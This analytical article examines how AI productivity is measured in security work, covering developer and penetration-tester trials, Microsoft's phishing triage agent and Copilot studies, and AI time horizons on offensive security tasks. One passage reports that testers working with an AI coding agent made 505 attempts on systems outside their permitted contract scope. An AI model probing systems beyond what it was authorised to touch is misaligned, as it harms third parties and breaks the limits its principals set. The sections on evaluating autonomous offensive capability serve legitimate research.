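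The experts' gains and losses with AI cancelled out. They got through some standard algorithms, such as a common method of encoding data, in less than half the time, but spent much longer on some of the functions that the researchers had written specially. Wrong answers from the AI also used up time. Three participants were given a suggestion of a security flaw that did not exist, and each spent more than three times as long as average on that function and reported the flaw in their write-up. Microsoft's grader had no instructions to look for false claims of this kind.

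Calculating a score per minute doesn't require fitting a line, but it relies on the assumption that every point takes equally long to earn. Someone who picks up 2 easy points in 10 minutes and stops earns 0.20 points per minute, while someone who solves the whole problem for 8 points in 80 minutes earns 0.10. The first person ranks higher, even though in a SOC the second would be the analyst who found the intruder.

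Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful or Harmful?*, plan a trial in which about 60 freelance developers will repair security flaws in code. Each will repair two programs with AI and two without, so the analysis can account for ability by comparing people with themselves. The developers will be paid a flat amount, which removes the reason to rush. They will see one set of tests while they work, and a hidden set will then check whether the flaw is gone. The researchers use the term "fake fix" for a repair that passes the visible tests but leaves the flaw in place.

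Participants have 30 minutes to repair each program. Averaging only the times of those who finish would leave out the slowest people, and recording 30 minutes for the rest would understate how long they needed. Biolo and colleagues will instead use survival analysis, which medical researchers use to account for patients who are still alive when a study ends. It treats an unfinished repair as one that needed at least 30 minutes.

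So far the researchers have published a pilot with eight doctoral students and a 20-minute limit. The average time was 13.82 minutes with AI and 15.59 without, but the group was too small to distinguish this 11% saving from chance. There were two fake fixes without AI and none with it, the opposite of what they had expected.

The remaining option is to fix the time and compare the work. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Automation* with 40 penetration testers, whom organisations pay to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. The researchers paired the testers by experience and randomly gave one in each pair an AI coding agent. Everyone had eight hours on a copy of the same network, for the same flat pay. This design avoids having to estimate how long the control group would have needed. Bono's phishing trial, described in the next section, also measures what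 analysts find in the time they spend.

The testers with AI reported an average of 15.3 valid findings, compared with 5.6 for those without it, or 2.7 times as many per hour. Their severity-weighted scores were 66 with AI and 27 without. The person with AI did better on both measures in 18 of the 20 pairs. However, a tester without AI had the highest score, and the group without AI found 16 weaknesses that nobody with AI reported, including one of the most severe. The gain is larger than the overall speed-up in any of the three Microsoft trials described above, and it doesn't depend on a regression.

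A penetration tester may attack only the systems listed in the contract. The 20 people with AI made 505 attempts on machines or networks outside the permitted list, and the 20 without it made 8. Four people accounted for most of the 505, but 15 of the 20 with AI made at least one such attempt, compared with 2 of the 20 without it. Yu and colleagues counted these attempts separately and took no points off for them. In a real contract, a tester could lose the client over a single scan of another company's network.

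## How is productivity measured when an AI agent takes work off the analyst's queue?

When an AI agent closes cases before an analyst sees them, researchers can count the threats that analysts find per minute of work. Time per case no longer works as a measure, because the agent changes which cases the analyst gets.

Suppose employees report 100 emails, 12 of them malicious, and an analyst needs 2 minutes for a harmless email and 5 for a malicious one. The whole queue takes 236 minutes, or about 2.4 minutes per email. If an agent correctly closes the 88 harmless emails, the analyst reads the other 12 in 60 minutes. The analyst's average time per email read roughly doubles to 5 minutes, even though the total time falls by about three quarters.

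Measuring time saved at equal accuracy does not solve this problem, because it compares people who do the same tasks, as in the access-policy trial by Bono and colleagues. Most of the time a triage agent saves comes from emails that the analyst never opens.

### Threats found per analyst minute

In a trial of Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent, Bono measured true positives per analyst minute, where a true positive is a malicious email that an analyst correctly identifies. According to Microsoft's documentation, the agent examines emails that employees report, closes those it classifies as harmless and leaves the rest open for an analyst.

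For analysts who read every email, the formula is

threats per minute = share of emails that are malicious × analysts' recall ÷ average minutes per email

For analysts who read only what the agent flags, it becomes

threats per minute = agent's precision × share of flagged threats that analysts confirm ÷ average minutes per flagged email

The agent's precision replaces the malicious share of the full queue because it is the malicious share of the shorter queue. In the example of 100 emails, an analyst who recognises 75% of threats finds 9 threats in 236 minutes without the agent, or one every 26 minutes. With the agent, the same analyst finds 9 threats in 60 minutes, or one every 7 minutes. This is a 3.9-fold gain, although the analyst is no faster or more accurate on any single email.

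### Microsoft's phishing trial

Bono took 93 emails that Microsoft employees had reported, of which experts judged 11 malicious and 82 harmless. Each of 167 professional analysts then judged 25 emails. Chance assigned them to three groups:

- 52 analysts had no agent and got their emails in random order.
- 56 saw the agent's verdict and a short explanation for each email, with the flagged emails first.
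- 59 got their emails in the same order as the second group, but nobody told them that an agent had sorted the queue.

The agent made no mistakes on the 93 emails, so Bono added false verdicts to see how analysts would react. A malicious email might be marked "not malicious" with a plausible reason taken from a harmless email. Each queue held 5 malicious and 20 harmless emails, with one wrong verdict in each group. The agent therefore flagged five emails, four of them correctly, for 80% precision and recall. The analysts who saw its verdicts knew that about 80% of its "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were right.

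All three groups judged all 25 emails, whereas the live product closes the ones it classifies as harmless. Bono simulated the product by keeping the analysts' answers on the flagged emails and using the agent's verdicts for the rest. The headline results come from this simulation, and no analyst in the trial worked with a shortened queue.

| Agent's precision and recall | Malicious share of emails | Threats found per minute, relative to no agent | Share of the gain from skipped review |
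|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12% | 6.5 times | 83% |
| 80% | 12% | 5.0 times | 78% |
| 100% | 20% | 4.0 times | 87% |
| 80% | 20% | 3.1 times | 83% |

To find how much of the gain came from skipped review, Bono ran the same simulation on the analysts who did not know about the agent. They could not have used its verdicts, so their gain must have come from the shorter queue.

The last row, which Bono calls pessimistic, uses an accuracy of 80%, close to what Microsoft measures on large samples. The perfect score is based on only 11 malicious emails, and an agent that catches 76% of threats would catch all 11 about one time in 20. For an inbox like Microsoft's, 5.0 is therefore a better estimate than 6.5.

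### Rebuilding the gain from the times

Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts spent more time on malicious emails and perhaps less on harmless ones. They spent 11% less time on the whole queue, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

| | Per malicious email | Per harmless email | Whole queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent visible | 2.8 | 1.8 | 50.5 |
| No agent | 1.9 | 2.4 | 56.9 |

The paper labels all of these figures as seconds per email, but they must be in minutes, and the last column must be the total for 25 emails. Without the agent, 5 malicious emails at 1.9 each and 20 harmless ones at 2.4 each add up to 57.5, close to the 56.9 in that column. Nobody could open 25 folders of evidence and judge them all in 57 seconds.

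The gain can be roughly recalculated from times in minutes. If 11 of 93 emails are malicious, analysts without the agent, who average 2.34 minutes per email and catch 79% of the threats, find one threat every 25 minutes. With a perfect agent, analysts spend 2.8 minutes on each flagged email and confirm 88% of them, or one threat every 3.2 minutes. The gain is about 7.9-fold, compared with the 6.5-fold gain that Bono reports.

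Part of the gap arises because the 2.8-minute average also includes the malicious email that the agent wrongly cleared, which the simulation leaves out. If analysts spent 1.8 minutes on that email, as they did on harmless ones, the flagged emails took about 3.05 minutes each and the gain falls to 7.2. Rounding could explain some of the rest.

The 7.9 is the product of three factors, and nearly all of the gain comes from the short queue. Every email in that queue is malicious instead of one in 8.5, which multiplies the threats per email read by 8.5. Analysts also confirm 88% of threats instead of 79%, a factor of 1.11, but they take longer over each email, a factor of 0.84.

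The same agent would therefore look less useful wherever employees report fewer harmless emails. At a malicious share of 30%, Bono finds a gain of only 2.0 to 2.6 times. Any filter that removes harmless cases will also produce a gain, even without a language model. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) describes a method that scores alerts by risk, so that a warning about a central server counts for more than one about an ordinary computer. One SOC that adopted it reported that the share of true alerts rose from 7.07% to 33%. If analysts spent as long on each alert as before and judged it as accurately, they would find 4.7 times as many threats per minute.

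### The threats that the agent closes

The formula for analysts with an agent includes the agent's precision but not its recall, so threats that the agent closes don't affect the score. Suppose 12 of 100 emails are malicious. One agent flags all 12, and another flags the 3 most obvious and closes the other 9. If analysts spend the same time on each flagged email and confirm the same share of them, both agents get the same score.

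Counting the attack alerts that AI systems wrongly close can reverse a ranking based on how few alerts they pass to analysts. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of recorded network activity that included an attack, and had several AI systems search the logs and either close each alert or pass it to an analyst. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 came from the attack. One system, which investigated each alert three times and took a majority vote, passed only 8.5% of all alerts to analysts but closed 54.2% of the attack alerts. The researchers' own system, in which one AI agent challenges a proposed verdict and another makes the decision, passed on 18.4% of all alerts and closed 3.1% of the attack alerts.

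About 97% of the alerts from the voting system were real, compared with 95% from the other system. If analysts spent the same time on each alert, the voting system would score slightly higher on threats found per minute, even though it missed 122 attack alerts and the other missed only 7. Both systems ran on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, and newer models may well miss fewer attacks. Threats found per minute would still need to be reported with the combined recall of agent and analysts.

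### Did the agent protect as well?

Bono also reports this combined recall. With a perfect agent, it rose from 79% to 88%. With an agent that passed on 80% of the threats, it was 70%, because analysts confirmed 88% of those. Adjusted for the analysts' experience, the estimated fall was 4 percentage points (p = 0.497). Bono concludes that the productivity gains "imply no protection costs".

The trial is too small to support that conclusion. Bono asked whether recall would stay within a narrow band, such as 3 points either side of manual review, and the estimated fall of 4 points is outside that band. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about 16 points worse to 8 points better. The agent would have failed a non-inferiority trial with a margin of 3 points.

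The adjustment is puzzling because it narrowed the gap by five points, and the difference in experience between the groups accounts for only about one of them. The least experienced analysts had a recall 8 to 9 points higher than the others, perhaps because junior staff triage more reported emails in their daily jobs. They made up 31% of the group without the agent and 20% of the group with it.

The trial's averages give an idea of what is at stake for 1,000 reported emails, 120 of them malicious, if flagged harmless emails take as long to read as flagged malicious ones:

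| | No agent | Agent with 80% precision and recall |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst time | 39 hours | 5.6 hours |
| Threats caught | 95 | 84 |
| Threats missed | 25 | 36 |
| Harmless emails marked malicious | About 310 | About 13 |

The agent saves about 33 hours and lets 11 more threats through, so it breaks even if each extra missed threat takes about three hours of work. With the adjusted fall of 4 points, the break-even point is about seven hours. Many missed phishing emails take less time than that, since at least one recipient was suspicious enough to report the message, but one that leads to a stolen password could take far more.

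Threats per minute also leaves out the time spent on false alarms after triage, so it understates the agent's benefit here. If the team spends ten minutes following up each harmless email that an analyst marks as malicious, the agent saves about 49 more hours.

### Relying on the agent's verdicts

Each queue contained one malicious email that the agent had wrongly cleared. Of the analysts who could see the agent's verdict, 46% (26 of 56) missed that email, compared with 17% (9 of 52) of those without the agent. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

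Researchers call this automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as relying too much on automated output and discounting information that contradicts it. The report cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort. In the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies found the effect and four did not, and the evidence was much weaker where experts did tasks from their own jobs. The size of the effect among Bono's analysts is notable because they were professionals judging real emails and part of their pay depended on accuracy.

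Trusting the agent was mostly sensible, though. Analysts who saw its verdicts cleared 86% of the legitimate emails that it had cleared, compared with 65% without its verdicts. Over a 25-email queue, seeing the verdicts led to about four fewer false alarms and 0.3 more missed threats.

The evidence is thin for Bono's claim that analysts did not simply accept the agent's malicious verdicts. Bono notes that analysts spent 53% more time on malicious emails, but the flagged emails came first in the queue, when people were still getting used to the task and probably worked more slowly. Bono also argues that seeing the agent's verdict made analysts no more likely to confirm its false alarms. They confirmed 54% of them with the verdict visible and 48% without it, and the trial is too small to tell whether that difference is real.

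### Should anyone read what the agent has closed?

Bono sees little benefit in showing analysts the emails the agent clears, because they tend to agree with those verdicts. But analysts who saw the agent's verdict still caught 54% of the threats it had cleared, all of which the live product would leave closed. Analysts who saw no verdict caught 83%, so a team that wants a second opinion should hide the agent's answer.

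That second opinion takes a lot of time. In the example of 1,000 emails, the agent flags 120 and closes 880, including 24 threats. Reading the 880 without seeing the agent's verdicts would take about 35 hours and find 20 threats. That is one every hour and three quarters, compared with one every 4 minutes in the flagged emails. Better agents leave even fewer threats in the closed emails. The agent in *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test on security incidents, missed 14 of 475 real threats, or 2.9%. At that rate, rereading the closed emails would find one threat every 12 hours or so. A team could instead read a random 100 closed emails each month, which takes about 4 hours, to estimate roughly how much the agent is missing.

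The comparison changes if the team wasn't reading the whole queue before it had the agent. *A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres* (2025) cites a study in which SOCs ignored 62% of alerts. With only 10 hours for the 1,000 emails, analysts without the agent would read about 256 and catch 24 threats. With the 80% agent, they would read everything it flagged and catch 84, with more than four hours to spare. An agent that misses a fifth of threats can still greatly improve protection for an overstretched team.

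Evidence from live systems is harder to interpret. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes software at the security company Sophos that learns from analysts' past decisions. Over six months it handled about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them, with a false negative rate of 1.36%. If that rate is the share of alerts worth investigating that the software closed, and if 13% of alerts were worth investigating, as in the training data, it closed about 5,700 such alerts. Sophos investigations contained about five alerts on average, so analysts may still have seen other alerts from the same attack. Because the software learns from analysts' decisions, it may also learn to close threats they used to overlook.

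Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 SOC staff and found that as they delegate more to AI, their concern shifts from false alarms to attacks that people miss because they rely on it. Microsoft lets analysts correct its agent's verdicts and teach the agent from the corrections, but analysts are far more likely to notice a false alarm in their queue than a threat the agent has closed. According to Microsoft, the product's dashboard shows the number of incidents handled, the mean time to triage, and the split between false and true positives. The agent classifies every email it closes as a false positive, so a threat it wrongly closes is counted as a false alarm unless somebody reopens the case.

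## What do response times in working security teams show?

Working security teams seldom run trials, but their software records when analysts open and close each incident. Microsoft used these records to compare teams that use its security assistant with teams that do not. By the third month, teams using the assistant closed incidents about 30% faster than expected. However, the margin of error around that estimate extends almost to zero, and the teams were not randomly assigned to use the tool.

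### When the clock starts

Suppose an attacker signs in to an employee's mailbox with a stolen password at 09:00. An alert appears at 09:40, and an analyst opens the incident at 10:10. At 11:00 the analyst disables the account, which locks the attacker out. The analyst then waits until 13:20 for the employee to confirm which emails are genuine, spends 40 minutes cleaning up the mailbox and writing the report, and closes the incident at 14:00.

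Time to detect runs from the start of the attack to the alert, here 40 minutes. Time to acknowledge runs from the alert until somebody starts work on it, here 30 minutes. Time to contain ends when the attacker can do no more damage, and time to resolve ends when the team closes the case. Mean time to resolution (MTTR) is the average time to resolve over many incidents.

Brown's *What is MTTR?*, a guide from the database company ClickHouse, lists repair, recovery, respond and resolve as possible meanings of the R. One incident can have a time to respond of 5 minutes and a time to resolve of 4 hours. Brown therefore thinks that differences between companies' published MTTR averages mostly reflect how each company measures it.

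Even two teams that agree on the R can get different numbers from the same incident:

| Clock starts when | Minutes until containment | Minutes until closure |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker signs in (09:00) | 120 | 300 |
| The alert appears (09:40) | 80 | 260 |
| The analyst opens the incident (10:10) | 50 | 230 |
| Hands-on time only | 50 | 90 |

A tool that cuts the analyst's hands-on time by 30% saves 27 minutes here. That shortens the time to closure by 12% measured from when the analyst opens the incident, and by 9% measured from when the attacker signs in. A reply from the employee two hours sooner would have cut the time from opening to closure by 52% without saving the analyst any work.

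The attacker had access for two hours, regardless of what happened after 11:00. A tool that only speeds up the report lowers the MTTR but doesn't shorten the attacker's access.

### How fast attackers move

A quicker response can limit the damage from an attack, and attackers have become much quicker. *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) summarises the breaches that Mandiant, Google's incident response company, investigated in 2025. Often one criminal group breaks in, for instance through a malicious advertisement or a fake browser update, and hands its access to a second group that steals data or spreads ransomware. The median time between the break-in and this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

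The first group used to sell its access on underground markets, but now it often works directly with the second group and installs that group's tools during the break-in. These arrangements matter most for ransomware. According to *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's post announcing the report, 30% of ransomware cases began with an earlier compromise, up from 15% the year before (Kutscher, 2026).

No analyst will deal with an alert in 22 seconds, so faster analysts cannot prevent the hand-off of access to a second group. But that group may not use its access immediately, and Mandiant advises security teams to remove the intruder before anyone starts working by hand inside the network. That means treating routine malware alerts as urgent. A fast response therefore matters a lot for alerts that look unimportant, which an overloaded team probably leaves until last.

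Responding faster doesn't help with an attack that nobody has noticed. In Mandiant's investigations, the median dwell time, or how long attackers were inside before anyone detected them, rose from 11 days to 14, and was 122 days for espionage cases. In 48% of the investigations, the victim first heard about the breach from an outsider or from the attacker. Mandiant investigates breaches that went badly enough for someone to call it in, so these figures exaggerate how often an ordinary SOC misses attacks. They do show that when a SOC misses an attack, most of the time passes before anyone detects it.

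### Why average response times mislead

Most incidents are short, and a few are very long. Benninghoff (2025), in *Measuring Incident Duration*, models a company that resolves half its incidents within 70 minutes, while 5% take more than nine hours. The model's average is 153 minutes, more than twice the median. Changes in the average from one quarter to the next depend heavily on how many very long incidents happened to fall in each.

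In *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a 2021 Google report, Davidovič used simulation to test whether a real improvement would show up in MTTR. The simulation randomly splits a set of incidents into two groups, shortens every incident in one group by a fixed percentage, such as 10%, and compares the two averages. Repeating this thousands of times shows how often the averages reveal the known improvement.

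Average response times often don't show real improvements. *Rethinking Reliability* (Nash, 2022) describes a repetition of Davidovič's simulation with about 7,000 incidents from nine or ten companies. In a third of the runs, the group with the shortened incidents had the longer average. Davidovič concludes that MTTR and similar statistics are "poorly suited for decision making or trend analysis". Both simulations used software outages, not attacks, but the durations of security incidents are skewed in much the same way.

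One remedy is the geometric mean, which is found by averaging the logarithms of the times and converting the result back to minutes. If five incidents take 10, 20, 40, 80 and 600 minutes, the ordinary average is 150 minutes and the geometric mean is 52, which is much closer to a typical case.

The geometric mean can mislead anyone paying for the hours, because it can fall much more than the total time. If a tool halves the time spent on each of the four shorter incidents but doesn't shorten the long one, the geometric mean falls by 43%, to 30 minutes, while the total time falls by only 10%.

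Even with the geometric mean, detecting an improvement takes many incidents. Benninghoff simulated a company that compares 100 incidents before a change with 100 after it. A statistical test detected a real 10% cut in response time only about 9% of the time, a 25% cut 38% of the time and a 50% cut 97% of the time. By the same calculation, it would detect a 30% cut about half the time. Detecting a 10% cut reliably takes about 4,000 incidents in each group, or 80 years of data at 100 incidents a year.

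Nash would rather drop MTTR and study incidents one by one. Benninghoff agrees that organisations should stop using MTTR, because the ordinary average is misleading, but thinks they should keep measuring how long incidents take. Eighty companies together could supply the same 8,000 incidents in a year.

### Microsoft's study of live operations

Bono, Grana and Xu (2024), in *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, pooled incidents in this way. They studied Security Copilot, the assistant that saved professionals 23% of their time in the laboratory trial. Their data came from customers' use of Defender XDR between 3 March and 30 August 2024. They measured time from when an analyst first opened an incident until someone marked it as resolved, which excludes detection and time in the queue. They also excluded incidents that took more than 12 hours.

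One study compared 89 organisations that used Copilot with 88 that did not, covering 95,522 incidents in total. The researchers used each organisation's industry, country, number of Microsoft security licences and similar facts to estimate how likely it was to adopt Copilot. They paired each adopter with the non-adopter whose estimated probability was closest. Two adopters were paired with the same non-adopter, so the comparison group has 88 organisations.

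The researchers used difference-in-differences, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues did for support agents, but compared ratios instead of minutes. Before adoption, the adopters took 58 minutes per incident on average and the matched organisations took 53. In the third month, the matched organisations took 52, about 2% less. Without Copilot, the adopters would presumably also have improved by 2%, to about 57 minutes. The study's estimated 30% reduction from that level would put them at about 40 minutes.

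Comparing response times as ratios makes sense because harder attacks probably lengthen all response times by a similar percentage. If they raise one team's average from 10 minutes to 12, they should raise another team's average from 100 minutes to 120. Comparing differences in minutes would mean expecting the second average to rise only to 102.

Logarithms turn ratios into differences, so the researchers fitted this model separately for each month after adoption, in simplified form:

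log(time) = α + η × (adopter) + γ × (after adoption) + β × (adopter and after adoption) + controls

The controls include the week, the incident's severity, the number of alerts in it and the products that raised them. The time saving is 1 − e^β, which was 30% in the third month, when β was −0.359. Because the model averages logarithms, this is a fall in the geometric mean. Bono and colleagues call it a fall in MTTR, but the two falls are equal only if Copilot shortened short and long incidents by the same percentage.

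| Month after adoption | Change in resolution time | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3% longer | 20% shorter to 33% longer | 0.82 |
| Second | 13% shorter | 34% shorter to 15% longer | 0.40 |
| Third and later | 30% shorter | 0.5% to 51% shorter | 0.049 |

The intervals in the table are calculated from the published standard errors, assuming they apply to β rather than to the percentage. For the third month, the 95% interval for β runs from −0.359 − 1.96 × 0.1806 = −0.713 to −0.359 + 1.96 × 0.1806 = −0.005, which converts to savings of 51% and about 0.5%. The assumption fits the published p-value of 0.049. If the standard error applied to the percentage, the p-value would be about 0.10.

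The third-month saving could be anything from negligible to half. The range is wide despite the 95,522 incidents because incidents handled by the same team share its staff, habits and software, so the study effectively compares 177 organisations.

Bono and colleagues suggest that the effect took three months to appear because teams were learning to use the tool. That is plausible, since the support agents in Brynjolfsson's study also kept improving for months. But the mix of organisations changed too. The data ended on 30 August, so the third month includes only organisations that adopted Copilot before July, which may have been the keenest to use it.

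### Doubts about the 30%

The biggest problem is that organisations chose whether to buy Copilot. Bono and colleagues give the example of a SOC that gets a larger budget and spends it on Copilot, more analysts and training at the same time. Its response times fall, but the records don't show which purchase caused the drop. Pairing organisations by industry and licences does not solve this, because neither reveals a budget rise. They also point out that the organisations willing to pay for Copilot were probably those with the most to gain, so even a correct estimate for them would be too high for everyone else.

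If Copilot caused the fall, one would expect heavier users to improve more. The main analysis included only organisations with at least 200 uses of Copilot, and changing that threshold to 100 or 400 left the estimate at 30%. This is a weak test because the groups overlap so much, but it adds no evidence that Copilot caused the fall.

The researchers dropped incidents longer than 12 hours because shift changes and new priorities affect them more than any tool does. In Benninghoff's model company, incidents that long are 3% of the total but take up 27% of the time. The limit can also bias the estimate in either direction. An incident that Copilot shortened from 14 hours to 10 would enter the data as a very slow one and count against the tool, while one that a wrong suggestion stretched from 10 hours to 14 would be excluded. Extending the limit to two days changed the estimate only slightly,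 to 32%, though the p-value rose to 0.064.

The result is more sensitive to very short incidents. Without the analysis's minimum incident time, the saving fell to 23% and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16). The analysis uses a logarithmic scale, on which the step from 10 seconds to a minute counts as much as the step from 100 minutes to 10 hours, so a batch of quick closures can move the estimate a lot. There are good reasons to exclude such closures, since many may be bulk clean-ups, but another reasonable choice would have produced a weaker main result. When the researchers also left out organisations with fewer than 20 incidents before or after adoption, the estimate returned to 30% (p = 0.06).

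Of the five alternative analyses in the paper's table, one is significant at the 5% level and three more at the 10% level. A further check compared each organisation that had at least 100 incidents before and after adoption with its own earlier record, and found a time saving of 34% (p = 0.039). This controls for lasting differences between organisations, but not for other changes that coincided with adopting Copilot, such as a budget rise in the same month.

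Bono and colleagues also cite similar results from randomised trials as support. They list a 34% cut in task time for novice support agents, but 34% is the increase in issues resolved per hour, which is equivalent to a 25% time saving. When all the listed figures are converted to time savings, they range from 21% to 56%, so almost any positive result would look consistent with them.

The study does not measure hands-on time either. Bono and colleagues cite an estimate that analysts spend 2.7 hours a day resolving incidents, and a 30% saving would be 49 minutes a day. But an analyst who has several incidents open at once, or who starts waiting to open each case until there is time to finish it, can shorten the recorded time without doing less work.

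### Closing cases early

When managers judge a SOC by its MTTR, analysts have a reason to lower it in ways other than working faster. Suppose a team has nine incidents that take 30 minutes each and one that takes 330, for an average of 60 minutes. If the analysts split the long case into six cases of 55 minutes, the average falls by 33%, to 40 minutes, although the total work is still 600 minutes.

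It is even easier to close the long case as harmless after half an hour. The average drops to 30 minutes, and if the attacker turns up again next week, the team can open a new incident and start timing from zero. In their talk *Incident Management Metrics That Matter*, de Vesine and Luck, two engineers at the software company Datadog, warn that MTTR creates perverse incentives of this sort.

Rootly's *Incident response metrics*, a guide from a company that sells incident software, recommends counting a reopened incident only once and publishing the median alongside the average. The median in the example stays at 30 minutes under both tricks, but it would also stay there if the team really did handle the long case in half the time.

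Reopened incidents are a useful check on whether a faster team is closing cases too early. *Generative AI in Live Operations* (Bono, Grana and colleagues, 2025) compared reopened incidents in 378 organisations that had adopted Copilot with those in a matched comparison group, between August 2024 and February 2025. In the third month after adoption, an incident was 68% less likely to be reopened than it would have been without Copilot, with an interval of roughly 29% to 86%. If Copilot users had been closing cases carelessly, the rate should have gone up.

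That estimate leaves out organisations that reopened more than 80% of their incidents, which the researchers regarded as anomalous. With those included, the fall is only 19% and could be due to chance. Three other versions of the analysis give falls of 70% to 74%, but none is statistically significant either (p = 0.13 to 0.14). The study also covers a later period than the study of response times, and different organisations, so it doesn't show that the teams that became faster also reopened fewer cases.

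Reopening also depends on somebody noticing the mistake. If an analyst closes a real attack as harmless and nobody finds out, the incident stays closed and counts as a success.

The 2025 study has three other measures, and the evidence for them is uneven. By the third month, incidents at organisations with Copilot contained 23% fewer alerts, about 2.5 instead of 3.2. Bono and colleagues read this as a sign that analysts were stopping attacks before they could set off more alerts. A team that repaired its noisiest detection rules in the same months would also see fewer alerts per incident. In all four alternative analyses, the fall could be due to chance.

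The best-supported result comes from IT administration. When two policies give the same device contradictory settings, such as different password rules, an administrator has to find and fix the conflict. Copilot has a feature that lists exactly which settings clash. Across 494 organisations and 207,804 conflicts, the time from detection to resolution was 54% shorter with Copilot, and alternative analyses gave savings of 38% to 56%. The analysis compared each organisation with its own earlier record. The measured time includes waiting, so the saving in hands-on time may be quite different.

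The last measure is the time analysts took to judge data-loss alerts, which appear when someone breaks a rule such as a ban on copying confidential files to a USB stick. It runs from when the alert appears, so it includes time in the queue. With Copilot, analysts who judged alerts by hand took 18% less time on real violations but saved almost no time on false alarms. The researchers suspect that false alarms often come in batches from one faulty rule, so an analyst who has understood the first can dismiss the rest quickly without help. If only 12% of alerts were real, as in Microsoft's sample of reported emails, and each took as long as a false alarm, an 18% saving on them would cut the total time by about 2%.

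## What do human completion times say about AI that does security tasks alone?

Researchers also use task time to rate AI systems that work without a person. They time people on a set of tasks, give the same tasks to an AI, and report the AI's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human time, that it completes at a stated success rate. An AI with a 50% time horizon of three hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person three hours.

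When AI does security tasks alone, human completion time only measures how difficult a task is. The AI's time horizon is the same whether it needs ten minutes or a whole day for a task that takes a human three hours.

### How researchers calculate a time horizon

METR introduced the method for software tasks in March 2025, and the security studies follow it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires skilled professionals, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as possible. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. The AI then attempts each task six times, and software marks each attempt as a success or a failure.

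The researchers fit a curve to these results:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, and p is the AI's chance of success. The number α is higher for more capable AIs, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The fraction p ÷ (1 − p) is the odds of success, so an 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1.

Suppose β is 0.69, so the odds of success halve each time the human time doubles. An AI with even odds on three-hour tasks then has odds of 2 to 1 (67%) on 90-minute tasks and 4 to 1 (80%) on 45-minute tasks. Its 50% horizon is three hours and its 80% horizon is 45 minutes.

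A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A long task also has to be a single piece of work. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. By the same rule, 1,000 alerts that take five minutes each are a five-minute task done 1,000 times. Much of the work in a SOC therefore counts as short tasks, even if it fills the week.

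### Whose time is the human time?

A horizon depends on the people whose times are used as well as on the AI. Suppose ten people try a security challenge with a four-hour limit. Four solve it, in 30, 60, 90 and 240 minutes, and the other six run out of time. The fastest time is 30 minutes, the geometric mean of the successes is 79 minutes, and the median for all ten people is more than four hours. An AI that solves half of all challenges like this one could have a horizon of 30 minutes, 79 minutes or over four hours, depending on which figure is used.

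| Source of the human time | Main problem | Effect on the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Timed experts | Average leaves out those who failed | Too short |
| Timed experts | They don't know the system beforehand | Too long, compared with in-house staff |
| Experts' guesses | Nobody has tested them | Either |
| Fastest team in a competition | The best team is much faster than a typical professional | Too short |
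| Median competitor | Many competitors are amateurs | Too long, compared with professionals |

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes METR's data to take the failed attempts into account, which raises the horizons by 28–47%. METR, however, thinks its human times are probably too long, because its contractors come to each task with much less background than a professional has at work.

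Timing people is expensive, and sometimes too few of them succeed, so some human completion times are experts' estimates. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that METR uses an estimate for 29% of its tasks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, relies on estimates more heavily. According to its May 2026 post, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, experts were timed on over a third of its security tasks, and the other times are estimates. The longest tasks, which distinguish the newest models, have the fewest timings.

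Competitions are an easy source of human completion times. In a capture-the-flag contest, teams prove they have solved a challenge by submitting a hidden piece of text. CyBench, a set of such challenges, uses the time of the first team to solve each one. That team may consist of several very good people. The recorded time may also include hours the team spent on other challenges, so some of these times are too long.

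*AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) combined CyBench with four other sets of tasks and found that the best models had a 50% horizon of six minutes. The tasks ranged from half a second to 25 hours of human time, and many of the times were estimates made with the help of AI. Peters used the CyBench times as the main reference point for the other competition tasks, and later agreed that this may help explain why the security horizons were so far below METR's software horizons.

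In 2025, the AI safety organisation Palisade Research ran contests for AI teams alongside human ones, and used the median competitor instead. It concluded that AI agents could reliably solve challenges that took a median participant up to an hour. That is ten times Peters's figure from the same year, although the challenges and the AI agents also differed. A median is also harder to interpret on difficult challenges, because only the strongest teams solve them and have a time to report.

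Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, went back to using professionals. According to 4o4 AI's *Import AI 452*, ten offensive security specialists, who attack systems to test them, calibrated the time estimates for 291 tasks. Even one timing per task would have meant about 29 tasks per person, so the estimates depend on the speed of very few people. Lyptus Research's recruitment notice, *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, offered them tasks matched to their skills. Specialists are probably quicker on such tasks than other security staff, which would make the AI time horizons shorter.

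### Budgets and ceilings

The results from security tasks look very different from each other, partly because the researchers chose different success rates and gave the AI different amounts of compute.

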